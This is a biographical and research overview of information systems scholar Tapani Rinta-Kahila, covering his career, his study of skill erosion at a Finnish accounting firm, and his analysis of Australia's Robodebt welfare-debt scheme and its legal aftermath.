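# Tapani Rinta-Kahila: career and research on automation, lost skills and harmful government algorithms

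## Career, posts and main collaborators

Tapani Rinta-Kahila is a Finnish-trained researcher in information systems (IS), the academic field that studies how organisations build, use and retire computer systems. He studies what happens after an organisation hands tasks or decisions to software, particularly the harm that can follow, such as when staff can no longer do a job that a program has been doing for them, or when citizens receive demands for money they do not owe. Since 1 April 2026 he has been an associate professor at Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki. His full title, according to Hanken's page *Tapani Rinta-Kahila*, is Associate Professor of Information Systems Science and Academy Research Fellow. The Research Council of Finland, a state funding agency, pays for the fellowship.

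He came to Hanken from the University of Queensland (UQ) Business School in Brisbane, Australia, where he still holds a research fellowship.

### The field and two of its terms

Information systems (IS) departments are usually part of business schools. IS researchers are more likely than computer scientists to study how a program affects the organisation that installs it, and why that organisation cannot remove it years later. Much of Rinta-Kahila's work consists of case studies, in which researchers examine a single organisation or system closely, typically through interviews and documents. This method lets researchers trace how a failure came about but not estimate how common such failures are, and that limit applies to most of his findings.

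His papers repeatedly use a term from the field, *sociotechnical system*, which means an organisation seen as people, tasks, structures and technology that affect one another. When a firm buys a program to process invoices, for example, the other parts change too. The clerks now check invoices instead of entering them, the firm hires for different skills, and it may no longer be obvious who is responsible for a mistake.

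*Algorithmic decision-making* (ADM) means handing decisions once made by people to automated systems. The system may be a form of AI that learns patterns from data, or it may only apply rules that a programmer wrote in advance. The case for which Rinta-Kahila is best known was of the second, rule-based kind. It was the automated scheme, known in Australia as Robodebt, through which the government claimed welfare overpayments from 2016. The scheme used very simple arithmetic and caused harm on a large scale.

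### Helsinki, Brisbane, Helsinki

Rinta-Kahila began publishing well before he had a doctorate. The earliest of the 44 works listed on the University of Queensland's page *Dr Tapani Rinta-Kahila* is a 2014 conference paper on what turns shoppers' intention to use self-service checkouts into actual use. He followed it with a 2016 paper on organisational inertia, or why organisations are slow to take up new systems, and a 2017 teaching case about Tieto, a company that was trying to bring business customers onto its electronic invoicing platform.

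Rinta-Kahila defended his dissertation at Aalto University School of Business in Helsinki on 9 November 2018. In Finland, doctoral candidates defend their work in public against an outside examiner, called the opponent, and a professor from the home university, called the custos, chairs the event. Aalto's *Defence of Dissertation in Information Systems Science, Tapani Rinta-Kahila, M.Sc. (Econ.)* lists Chee-Wee Tan of Copenhagen Business School as the opponent and Esko Penttinen of Aalto as the custos. The degree was Doctor of Science (Economics and Business Administration).

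Rinta-Kahila's dissertation, *Pulling the plug* (2018), is about how organisations stop using computer systems. It consists of a 75-page summary and four papers, three of which were still under submission. Journal publication followed later, in 2021 for a study of customers who lost their self-checkouts and in 2023 for the study of an accounting firm whose staff had lost a skill to software. By then he had been in Australia for some years, so a good part of what he published from Brisbane is based on Finnish material.

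His publications date his move from Aalto to the University of Queensland (UQ) to between November 2018, when he still used an Aalto address, and 2020, when he was first author of a report for government leaders that UQ issued jointly with the German software company SAP. An older UQ profile lists him as a lecturer, roughly an assistant professor in North American terms, and the current one lists him as a senior lecturer, the next grade up. Both profiles are undated, but the older one stops at works from 2024 and lacks an award he received that December, while the current one includes the award and works up to 2026, so he was probably promoted in between. The UQ Business School staff directory, also undated, instead lists him as a senior research fellow and an affiliate of the university's Centre for Enterprise AI. At UQ he was also associate advisor on two doctoral projects, one about AI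 service agents in live streaming and the other about data-driven organisations.

In 2024 he took up a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA), a fellowship from the Australian Research Council, for a project on how people keep their expertise when AI does more of their work. He appears to hold it alongside his Finnish post. The best evidence is Marlene Günsberg's *New research project explores how government AI can go wrong*, Hanken's announcement of the four-year project he leads there, because it covers both the new appointment and the fellowship. It gives the April 2026 starting date and describes him as a DECRA fellow at the University of Queensland. The university lists the grant among his current funding, with an end date of 2028, though its older profile gave 2027. Hanken's own profile of him doesn't mention an Australian post. How he divides his time between the two positions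 is not public.

Aalto University's page *Tapani Valtteri Rinta-Kahila* also lists him as a visitor in the Department of Information and Service Management, and he was still publishing with people there in 2025.

### The Finnish collaborators

Esko Penttinen, a professor at Aalto University School of Business, is Rinta-Kahila's longest-standing co-author. He supervised Rinta-Kahila's dissertation and chaired its defence, and had already co-written the 2014 checkout paper. Together they have written about electronic invoicing, shoppers, and automation at Nokia's software business. In recent years they have worked together most on technical debt, the future costs an organisation builds up when it takes shortcuts in its software or keeps old technology running. In 2023 they and Kalle Lyytinen, another senior figure in the field, published a study of an organisation that tried to replace an ageing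 system and became trapped in such debt. It appeared in *MIS Quarterly*, one of the field's leading journals.

Joona Ruissalo has worked with both men on how organisations can reduce technical debt. One of their papers, from 2024, is about documentation debt, which arises when nobody has kept a proper written account of how a system works. Ruissalo also co-wrote the accounting study, which has five authors.

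Antti Salovaara, another of the five, is a researcher in human–computer interaction at Aalto, so he starts from how people understand and use a machine, while his co-authors tend to start from the organisation. He joined Rinta-Kahila and Penttinen on an early version of the accounting study, a conference paper from January 2018, and kept working on it until the journal version five years later. In between, the three of them worked with Aleksandre Asatiani, Pekka Malo and Per Rådberg Nagbøl on how an organisation can safely use an AI model when nobody can fully explain how it reaches its outputs. They published two papers on this, one for managers in 2020 and one for researchers in 2021.

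Rinta-Kahila has worked on two separate subjects with Wael Soliman, who was at the University of Jyväskylä in central Finland during their early work together. The first is the subject of Rinta-Kahila's dissertation. They wrote its opening paper together, a review of what earlier researchers meant by organisations or users giving up a system, and Soliman also co-authored the accounting study. The second subject, which has little to do with automation, is crowdturfing, a trade in which businesses pay crowds of people to pose as genuine customers or followers online. They studied it from 2017, looking at how the sellers justify what they do. The title of a 2023 journal article includes the sellers' main defence, that what they do is unethical but not illegal.

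### The Australian collaborators

Rinta-Kahila had worked with all four of his co-authors on the Robodebt paper before it appeared. The five of them wrote the 2020 report with Ian Ryan and Ryan van Leent of SAP.

Ida Someh is an associate professor at UQ Business School, and Marta Indulska is a professor there and the school's Director of Research. Both belong to the Centre for Enterprise AI, as does Rinta-Kahila. They study how organisations use data and AI, and were his regular partners on the four SAP reports from 2020 to 2023. The reports contain advice for public agencies on matters such as explaining an AI system's decisions and redesigning jobs around it. SAP, which sells software to governments, funded the second stage of that research in 2021 and 2022. The academic papers on Robodebt are a separate body of work. Someh has continued to work with him, and Hanken School of Economics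 lists a 2026 conference paper by Akbarighatar, Rinta-Kahila and Someh on two cases of what they call algorithmic incompetence in public services.

Nicole Gillespie, who was at UQ when the Robodebt paper came out, studies trust within organisations and in technology, which is also the theme of her later work with Rinta-Kahila. In 2023 they and others published a paper on how an AI-enabled community safety service could benefit the people it affects and how it could leave them exposed. In 2026 largely the same group published an article in the *Information Systems Journal* on how a public service can demonstrate that its use of AI deserves trust.

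Shirley Gregor of the Australian National University in Canberra is the most senior of the four and the only one from outside Brisbane. She is best known for her work on what counts as a theory in information systems and what different kinds of theory are for. In 2024 the Association for Information Systems (AIS), the field's international scholarly body, gave her its LEO Award for lifetime achievement.

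In the University of Queensland's publication list up to 2024, no paper has authors from both the Finnish four and the Australian four, apart from Rinta-Kahila himself. The Finnish papers are mostly about companies and their staff, while the Australian ones are mostly about governments and citizens.

### Awards

"Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness" won two of his main prizes, both in 2023. He wrote this study of Robodebt with Someh, Gillespie, Indulska and Gregor for the *European Journal of Information Systems*.

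One is the Stafford Beer Medal, which the OR Society, a British association for operational research, gives each year for the most outstanding contribution in that journal to the philosophy, theory or practice of information systems. The medal is named after a former president of the society who applied cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, to management. Only papers from the preceding year's volume are eligible. The Robodebt paper went online in 2021 but belongs to the 2022 volume, so it received the medal in 2023.

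The other prize, the Best Information Systems Publications Award, covers the whole field, while the medal compares papers within a single journal. According to the Association for Information Systems' *Best Publications*, journal editors nominate the best paper they published in the previous year, and a committee of the association's Senior Scholars narrows the nominations to semi-finalists. The Senior Scholars then choose up to five winners, in some years by a vote and in others after an in-depth review. The association's *AIS Honors Top IS Leadership and Research at ICIS 2023* (2024) lists the Robodebt study as one of five winners, along with papers on racial bias in customer service on Twitter and on how bots spread information there. The association honoured the winners at its 2023 annual conference in Hyderabad.

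Rinta-Kahila received the 2024 AIS Early Career Award at the International Conference on Information Systems (ICIS) in Bangkok. The Association for Information Systems' *AIS Celebrates Excellence in Leadership at ICIS 2024* (2025) lists six recipients of the award, which recognises a person's research, teaching or service rather than a single publication. According to the association's *AIS Early Career Award*, a candidate with a doctorate must have earned it no more than seven years before the nomination, and nobody can win twice. Nominees should have contributed to the discipline both globally and in their own country or region. Rinta-Kahila is also an associate editor for several of the field's conferences, including ICIS, and reviews for most of its leading journals.

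The University of Queensland also lists several honours it has given him, without dates. The business school and its parent faculty each recognised him for early-career research excellence. He received a university award for industry engagement and a faculty award for research engagement and impact, both for his work with SAP. The university also describes his Aalto dissertation as award-winning, but does not name the prize.

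## Doctoral research and the accounting firm that lost a skill

Information systems (IS) researchers have written far more about why people and organisations adopt computer systems than about how they stop using them. Rinta-Kahila's dissertation, *Pulling the plug*, is about *IS discontinuance*, an organisation's or user's decision to stop using a system, with or without a replacement. He asked what the term means, how organisations retire a system, and what happens afterwards. Only one of the dissertation's four papers deals with the automation of office work, and his research on lost skills grew out of that paper.

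### The four papers

The first paper, *Toward a refined conceptualization of IS discontinuance* (Soliman and Rinta-Kahila, 2020), reviews 55 studies from 1991 to 2017 and finds that researchers used "discontinuance" for different things. Some meant dropping a program soon after adopting it, while others meant giving it up after long use, taking a break from it or switching to a competitor. A few meant using it less. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila proposed five forms, among them rejection, quitting, temporary discontinuance and replacement. They also pointed out that theories of why people adopt systems may not explain why organisations drop seemingly up-to-date ones. One of their examples is the supermarket chain Lidl, which spent seven years and roughly half a billion euros developing a new inventory system, then abandoned it and went back to its old ones.

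The second paper, *Caught in between* (Rinta-Kahila, 2018), examines an organisation that brought in a new system but never managed to switch off its legacy system, an old one that its daily work still depended on. This paper led to the 2023 *MIS Quarterly* article on technical debt that he wrote with Penttinen and Lyytinen. *Stuck in the Middle* (Rannisto, Penttinen and Rinta-Kahila, 2025) describes the same problem at another organisation, which installed new business-intelligence software, used by companies to analyse their own data, but failed to retire the old version.

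The fourth paper is about discontinuance from the customer's side. Its published version appears to be *Customer reactions to self-checkout discontinuance* (2021), a study of how shoppers respond when a retailer removes its self-checkouts and goes back to staffed tills. It was a natural field experiment, meaning that the change happened in ordinary business rather than in a laboratory. The researchers surveyed two groups of customers before and after the removal, and studied what people thought of the technology and how they shopped.

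The third paper is about an accounting firm that retired a program and found that its staff could no longer do the program's work.

### The firm and its software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues published two papers on the accounting case. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) gave an early account based on 18 interviews. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) extended it to 25 interviews with 16 people, held between 2016 and 2020, and added a causal model.

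The researchers call the firm AccComp. It is a Finnish company with almost 1,000 employees, and part of its business is doing other companies' accounts. In November 2016 the researchers interviewed 13 accountants and managers about automation in general, not lost skills in particular. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task that a program used to do. The researchers then interviewed a specialist at the national association of accounting firms and two managers at the company that sold the program, and went back to the affected staff in 2017 and 2020.

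The task was fixed asset management, or keeping accounts of long-lasting property such as buildings, machinery and cars. When a company buys a machine, it spreads the cost over several years, and accountants call each year's share depreciation. In Finland, a company can record one amount of depreciation in its accounts and a different amount for tax. If nobody keeps track of the difference, it builds up over the years until it is very hard to trace. The law and the tax office give little practical advice on how to do this, so accountants learn it mostly by doing it.

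From 2008 AccComp left most of this work to a specialised program. According to the 2018 paper, the firm used it for longer, over a decade in all. The accountants entered what each asset had cost and how to depreciate it, and the program did the calculations and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's own form. Regular updates kept the program in line with changes in the law, and it supplied answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask. Errors and unclear items, which had been frequent in the firm's reports, almost disappeared, and the accountants seldom had to deal with the tax office any more.

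In 2015 senior managers decided to retire the program and the main accounting system and run everything on one standard platform, without realising how much the program did. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do that work in Excel. They had told the managers beforehand which features they would need, but they could not ask for functions they did not know existed. According to one accountant, the people planning the change rejected a "luxury feature" without knowing that it allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation.

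Some months after the change, clients and the tax office began asking why figures in the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been allocating the differences. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the program's vendor to trace the errors and produce correct tax reports, and one accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. The employee who knew the program best had already left, unhappy with the decision to retire it.

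The accountants pleaded for the automation to come back. The managers were unmoved because they thought the knowledge should be in the accountants' heads, not in a computer system. So the accountants relearned the task by doing it. They looked up old client records in the retired program and copied its report forms into Excel to work out how it had arrived at its figures. They read the tax rules and the program's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments. The firm ran workshops on example cases and made chamber of commerce courses compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Later the firm tried to automate some of the more repetitive steps in the new system.

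### The causal model

Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors call this kind of software, which takes over knowledge work, *cognitive automation*. They call what happened to the accountants *skill erosion*, which means losing, or failing to develop, the knowledge needed for a task that has been automated.

To explain it, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues used system dynamics, a method of drawing how the parts of an organisation affect one another in loops. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as a thermostat does, while a reinforcing loop makes the change bigger. They started from a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden", in which people relieve the symptom of a problem with a quick fix and become less able to solve the problem itself. In their example, someone tired from bad sleep drinks coffee, does nothing about the sleep, and comes to depend on the caffeine.

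The problem in the model is a burdensome task, which at AccComp was fixed asset management. It was burdensome because the law changed often and some clients had large and complicated assets. There were two ways to relieve the burden.

The slow way is *mindful conduction*, which means doing or supervising a task attentively. It has three facets: following the steps of the task (activity awareness), keeping one's knowledge current (competence maintenance) and checking the result (output assessment). People who work this way become more skilled and find the task easier, but only after a delay. The quick way is to rely on automation, which relieves the burden immediately but doesn't build skill. Both are balancing loops, and a firm can use both at once. For example, an accountant can leave every calculation to a program and still follow what it does and check the result.

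The trouble comes from *complacency*, a side effect of relying on automation in which people assume the system is working correctly without checking. The program at AccComp hardly ever made a mistake, so the accountants had little reason to pay attention to it, and all three facets of mindful conduction suffered.

Activity awareness declined because the accountants no longer needed to know what went on behind the screen. The program had a help function that explained the logic of its calculations, but they rarely used it. John, their team leader, said afterwards that they should have used it more. (All the names are the researchers' pseudonyms.)

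One accountant was officially responsible for maintaining the staff's competence, and went to outside training and then taught the others. Amy, one of them, recalled that she often stopped listening in these sessions, since the program would handle any new rules anyway. Her colleague Mary said that accountants could get by with knowing less because the software understood it all for them.

The accountants skipped output assessment and sent the program's reports to the tax office without examining them, although they were legally responsible for their contents. When tax officials had a question, Mary pasted the program's suggested answer into her reply. The head of the unit, who knew fixed asset management well, once asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the program's report.

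Complacent workers pay less attention to the task, so they lose skill or never acquire it. With less skill, they would find the task harder to do themselves, so they have more reason to rely on the program. This is the model's first reinforcing loop, and nobody notices it as long as the program works.

A second reinforcing loop involves the managers. Relying on the program saved time and improved the firm's performance, so they became complacent too. They encouraged the other accountants to attend outside training but did not require it, and they never assessed anyone's skills in fixed asset management. John said that nobody recognised the danger at the time. Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors add that outside pressure can interrupt this loop in some professions. Hospitals, for example, have to show that their staff are still competent.

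The program's reliability and ability to handle complicated cases also made people more willing to depend on it. The accountants could have learned the task from its explanations, but in practice they mainly took reassurance from knowing an explanation was there if they ever needed one.

The interviews support most of these links well, because the accountants describe in some detail how trusting the program led them to stop paying attention. The evidence is weaker for the link from lost skill to greater reliance, which closes the first circle. The accountants already left nearly everything to the program while it was running, so their reliance could hardly grow. The best evidence for this link is that they wanted the automation back once they had to work without it. But they also found the manual work tedious, and might have wanted the automation back even if they had kept their skills.

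### How far the finding reaches

The researchers studied a single firm because a person's knowledge can't be observed directly, let alone watched as it fades over several years, and surveys are poorly suited to measuring it. Firms are also reluctant to let outsiders study a failure like this one. AccComp was therefore what methodologists call a revelatory case, one that gives researchers access to something they normally can't study. Penttinen made the same point in an interview for Athow (2025), *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI...*, and recalled that the study began with an accountant's passing remark. In the follow-up interviews, the researchers tried not to lead people and did not use the term "skill erosion" unless the interviewee used it first.

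The evidence is still narrow. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced skill erosion themselves. Nobody tested their knowledge before, during or after their use of the program, so the finding depends on what they remembered and on the errors that came to light. The study also had no comparison. In 2018 the researchers suggested a much stronger test, which would study several similar firms that had used the same software, including some that had kept it.

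It is also unclear how much of the missing skill people had ever had. Amy and Mary both joined the department around the time the program was introduced. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' 2018 paper mentions one accountant who had never done fixed asset management without the software and so had no manual skill to lose. The definition of skill erosion covers such a person, because it includes failing to develop a skill. The difference matters to a manager, though, because an experienced accountant may only need regular practice, while a new one has to learn the task.

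To find out whether the model made sense outside AccComp, the authors presented it to two practitioners at each of two other accounting companies in November 2022 and January 2023. The sessions lasted 60 and 90 minutes. All four participants considered skill erosion a real and timely problem and thought the model described it well, though they said the diagram would have been hard to follow without a written explanation. The sessions are better evidence of the model's usefulness to practitioners than of its validity, which the authors use them to support. The authors had chosen the participants partly for their interest in the subject, and four people finding a diagram plausible does not show that its causal links are right.

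Earlier research gives the finding some independent support, but the results are mixed. In their 2018 literature review, Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors cite studies in which auditors who had used computerised decision aids for a long time knew less about their subject and were less able to apply it. But they also cite one study in which company-wide planning software did not deskill employees, and another in which workers made up for knowing less about the task by knowing more about the system. In public administration, greater use of computers went together with higher demands on both technical and social skills. Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors suggest that the results differ partly because skill erosion stays hidden while the automation is running. That is plausible, but it means that only a study that observes people working without the software can provide evidence for or against skill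 erosion.

Rinta-Kahila pointed out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, a 2024 article for general readers, that the program at AccComp followed rules people had written. It did not use machine learning, so the case may not apply to AI. Some researchers reserve the term "cognitive automation" for systems that learn, but he and his co-authors define it more broadly. *Navigating the Challenges of Cognitive Automation*, a forthcoming teaching case by Rinta-Kahila, Ruissalo and colleagues, applies the term to systems ranging from simple rule-based ones to large language models.

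People may not react in the same way to every system the broad definition covers. The accountants at AccComp grew complacent about a program that was nearly always right and could explain its results. The 2023 article argues that skill erosion is more worrying when nobody can follow how an AI model works, because the people responsible for its output are then less able to step in. But it also cites research in which professionals ignored an AI system's advice because it came without an explanation, and people who ignore a system do not lose their skills to it. The skill-erosion model may well hold for AI tools that people trust and stop checking, but the accounting case cannot show how common that is.

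Another argument is that AccComp's mistake was retiring a good program, and that adopting it did no harm. The arrangement worked for seven years, and the trouble began only when managers ended it. Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors agree that losing a skill is harmless if the skill is truly obsolete, as when drivers no longer change gears by hand, but they do not think this skill was obsolete. The accountants remained legally responsible for the tax reports, and misconduct in tax reporting can mean higher taxes for the company or, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant. A firm whose staff can no longer do the work themselves also depends on its software vendor, which can then demand better terms. John, the team leader, was glad that his team understood the work again, but he also said that profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was the way to go.

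### What he tells general readers

In his 2024 article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, Rinta-Kahila said that organisations should not miss the opportunities AI offers but should know about the risk to their skills. His advice follows the three facets of mindful conduction: paying attention to what the system is doing, keeping your own knowledge up to date, and assessing the results critically even when they look fine. He applied this to driving with a navigation app, where a driver can study the map before setting off, watch the road signs on the way and think afterwards about whether the route was a good one. The advice is sensible, but the accounting study did not test it, and the 2023 article leaves it to future research to find out which measures prevent skill erosion.

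In an interview for Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* he was more resigned about the general trend. People have always come to rely on the technologies they invent, he said, and "the train has gone". The remaining question is which skills to keep, and he said that depends on the context. Airline pilots, for example, must still be able to fly when the automation fails. He also mentioned early evidence that people who understand how AI systems work are less likely to over-rely on them, because they know the systems' limits.

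Two of his co-authors, Penttinen and Ruissalo, made more specific proposals in a 2025 interview with Athow. Penttinen recommended control points at which employees have to show that they understand what an automated system has done. Ruissalo suggested regular workshops on unusual cases, training without automation, and audits in which staff must justify the system's output. He was particularly concerned about junior employees, who have fewer chances to learn a job if they spend most of their time evaluating an AI tool's output.

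## The Robodebt study

Robodebt was often wrong, unlike the program that the accountants at AccComp trusted, which was nearly always right. Its errors affected welfare recipients who had no say in whether the government used it. *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2022) examines how the scheme started, why it lasted for years and how it lost its legitimacy. The paper first appeared online in 2021, two years before a royal commission reported on Robodebt.

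### How the scheme worked

Centrelink, the part of Australia's welfare agency that pays unemployment benefits, bases many payments on what a person earned each fortnight. Recipients report those earnings as they go. The tax office's records showed only people's annual earnings, so nobody could compare the two directly.

Robodebt's designers got around this with *income averaging*. The software took a person's income from the tax records, spread it evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference. Anyone who did not provide enough evidence ended up with a debt.

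In a made-up example, someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. They correctly report zero earnings each fortnight on benefits. Their income for the year is A$26,000, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. On that basis they seem to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits and been overpaid 13 times, although they owe nothing. The average is also A$1,000 too low for each fortnight in work, but that error cannot cancel the other one because the person was not receiving benefits then.

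Averaging is only reliable for people with steady earnings, and many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. Justice Murphy wrote that ministers and senior officials should have seen this in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved the first settlement with Robodebt's victims. The court declared a debt invalid if officials had relied solely on averaged tax data, without other evidence that the person's income was steady, but it did not rule out averaging altogether.

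Centrelink already matched its data against tax records before Robodebt, but caseworkers treated a mismatch as "raw data", as Rinta-Kahila put it in *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*, a 2022 University of Queensland article for managers. They checked the mismatch by hand and contacted the person or the employer before claiming any money. Robodebt removed that step and sent the letters without anyone looking at them.

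Recipients now had to do the checking. *Managing unintended consequences of algorithmic decision-making* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2023), a teaching case for business students, describes how people had to find old bank statements and get payslips from former employers, sometimes for many different jobs. The letters did not mention the averaging method or give the compliance helpline's number, and many went to old addresses. Staff had instructions to send callers to an online portal instead of looking into their cases, and could not always explain how the system had arrived at a debt. Centrelink deducted the money from people's benefits or tax refunds. If there was nothing to deduct from, it passed overdue debts to private collection agencies.

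### From the launch to the courts

Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors date Robodebt from 2016, when most people first heard of it. It had begun as a pilot in 2015, and the courts count debts from July of that year. It went fully online in September 2016, according to The Mandarin's *Robodebt, algorithmic accountability and the law of averages*.

Complaints grew so quickly that two inquiries were under way by early 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, recommended significant changes but took no position on whether Centrelink could lawfully make citizens disprove a debt. A Senate committee considered that a critical problem and called on the government to suspend the programme.

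The government kept Robodebt going and followed the Ombudsman's recommendations. Between April 2017 and October 2018 Centrelink introduced two revised versions. The letters now disclosed the averaging and warned people what would happen if they did not respond. Centrelink also improved the portal, trained its staff and hired temporary workers for the helplines. In 2019 the Ombudsman reported "significant progress". But the software still averaged people's incomes, and recipients still had to prove they did not owe the money.

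People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions, and it routinely overturned the debts. Centrelink accepted each ruling but did not apply it to anyone else, so people who did not appeal still had to pay. Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal who had ruled against the scheme, lost his post there in September 2017 and became one of its best-known critics.

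In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a public body that provides free legal help, took the government to court on behalf of one recipient. In November 2019 the Federal Court ruled that income averaging was not enough to establish a debt, according to the Australian Senate. The teaching case mistakenly attributes this ruling to a state court. The government froze automated debt collection, took back responsibility for proving debts and began reviewing past debts. That same month the law firm Gordon Legal started a class action, during which the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone.

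The Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. In June 2021 the court approved a settlement that newspapers, the University of Queensland and the teaching case put at about A$1.8 billion. Most of that sum was debts the government had already promised to withdraw, including the A$751 million it was refunding, so the teaching case is misleading when it calls the settlement a payment. The new money was A$112 million, and the class had to pay its lawyers out of that.

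In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. Of the additional money, A$475 million is for compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which takes longer but may bring much more. For the first time, people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them can also claim, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. The judge wrote that many cases of deaths connected to the debts had been documented.

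The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The withdrawn debts and the two settlements add up to that amount, so about A$1 billion of it seems to be money the government demanded but never collected.

### How the paper explains it

In the paper's title, *destructiveness* means the extreme end of a system's unintended consequences, where the harm reaches society as a whole. Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors argued that researchers had warned about such effects but had rarely studied them in a government programme. In Robodebt, they point to severe distress among citizens and Centrelink staff. The teaching case includes the testimony of a student who had contemplated suicide after receiving a debt notice, and a union's report that many staff had left because they could not handle the stress.

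The paper is a case study of one programme. The teaching case, by the same five people, draws on the Ombudsman's and Senate committee's reports, on submissions from the union, Victoria Legal Aid and the protest movement #NotMyDebt, and on journalism. It cites no interviews with the officials who designed the scheme. Its sources are good evidence of what recipients and front-line staff went through, but much weaker evidence of what ministers and senior officials knew.

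The authors combined *systems thinking* with the idea of *organisational limits*. Systems thinking means studying how the parts of a whole affect one another over time, as the accounting study did with its loops. Organisational limits are constraints on what an organisation and its people can do. Technical design limits what a system can handle, management policy limits what workers may do, and political and cultural biases limit how rationally managers decide. In Robodebt, the software could not deal with irregular work, staff could not investigate the cases of people who called, and leaders did not take the warnings seriously.

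The authors attribute the programme's start to political tunnel vision. The ruling party had promised to balance the budget by cracking down on welfare fraud, and its leaders regarded recipients as suspects. They set a target of A$2.3 billion in recovered overpayments. The risk plan listed only a shortage of resources and omitted any harm to citizens. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents charities and community groups, warned that aggressive automated debt recovery could cause significant hardship. The government's digital agency said it had been "locked out" of the project, and nobody tested whether the software would overestimate debts.

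Three features of the programme's design kept people from correcting it once it was running. Co-author Shirley Gregor listed them for the Australian National University as little human oversight, a reversed burden of proof and compulsory self-service. Together they removed most of the points at which a person could have noticed and fixed a mistake. They also created a feedback loop in which confused recipients flooded the call centres, overworked staff had less time for each caller, and callers became more distressed.

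Leaders had reasons to continue the scheme. By the end of 2018, the department reported that it had collected about A$865 million. Alan Tudge, the minister in charge, had insisted in early 2017 that the system worked and that the government would keep it. The authors argue that economic and political incentives, along with the difficulty of reversing earlier decisions, locked the government into a failing course. The revisions probably also helped sustain the scheme, because they gave the Ombudsman progress to report without changing how debts were calculated.

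The last stage is delegitimisation, when a programme loses its accepted right to operate. Activists, journalists and Carney had argued for years that the debts were baseless, and the tribunal had agreed in one case after another. Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors treat the legal action of 2019 as the turning point, and the timing supports them. The scheme continued through almost three years of bad publicity and two inquiries, then stopped in the month the Federal Court ruled on it. The court could settle whether the scheme was legal, which the Ombudsman had left open. The earlier campaigning still mattered, because it helped people to challenge their debts.

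### What the royal commission changed

The government set up a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, in August 2022. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had far more evidence than any academic could have collected, including over 958,000 government documents and the testimony of 115 witnesses.

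Holmes confirmed much of what Rinta-Kahila and his co-authors had argued about the political climate. She described how Scott Morrison, who became social services minister in December 2014 and was later prime minister, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The scheme developed in that climate and passed through Cabinet "with remarkable speed". Her findings also support their account of how the scheme survived. The Goulburn Post reported that she accused Tudge of using the media to discourage criticism and limit scrutiny of the scheme's flaws. The teaching case describes an episode of this kind, in which Centrelink gave a critical blogger's private information to a writer who then published a rebuttal.

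The commission mainly added findings about the law. The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. In passages that Justice Beach quoted in the Federal Court of Australia, Holmes found that lawyers at Social Services had already advised in late 2014 that the legislation required officials to consider what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so averaging might not comply. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law, and Morrison agreed that the departments should work on one.

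By early March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed and did not mention legal risks. Holmes wrote that its drafters avoided the question "by the simple expedient of not mentioning averaging", and that they falsely claimed the method of assessing income would stay the same.

This contradicts part of the academic account. Government lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme began, but their warning was left out of the papers that went to Cabinet. The teaching case lists legal experts among the people whom the designers largely excluded, which suggests that the government did not know about the problem because it had not asked. Holmes found that Human Services employees had conceived the scheme by early 2015 and that ministers then took it up, whereas the teaching case traces it to a crackdown by a newly elected government in 2016.

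It is harder to say whether the consequences were "unintended", as both the paper and the teaching case describe them. Officials wanted savings, and the commission's findings do not suggest that they wanted to cause distress. But organisational limits better explain why people fail to see a problem than why they leave a known one out of a document. Lewis and Jones, in *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*, quote Holmes's description of the scheme as a saga of "venality, incompetence and cowardice". The limits model explains the incompetence well, but the venality and cowardice less well. The authors left some room for this in their University of Queensland article, where they wrote of leaders' "inability or unwillingness" to foresee the harm.

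Justice Murphy read the case the same way when he approved the first settlement in June 2021. He found little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. He had not seen the documents that the commission later made public. Those documents led to the new claim behind the 2026 settlement, misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The case settled before trial, so the court never decided what any individual official had known. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later investigated six people whom Holmes had referred to it, but did not re-examine the whole scheme. Her report remains the fullest account of it.

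### How far one case can reach

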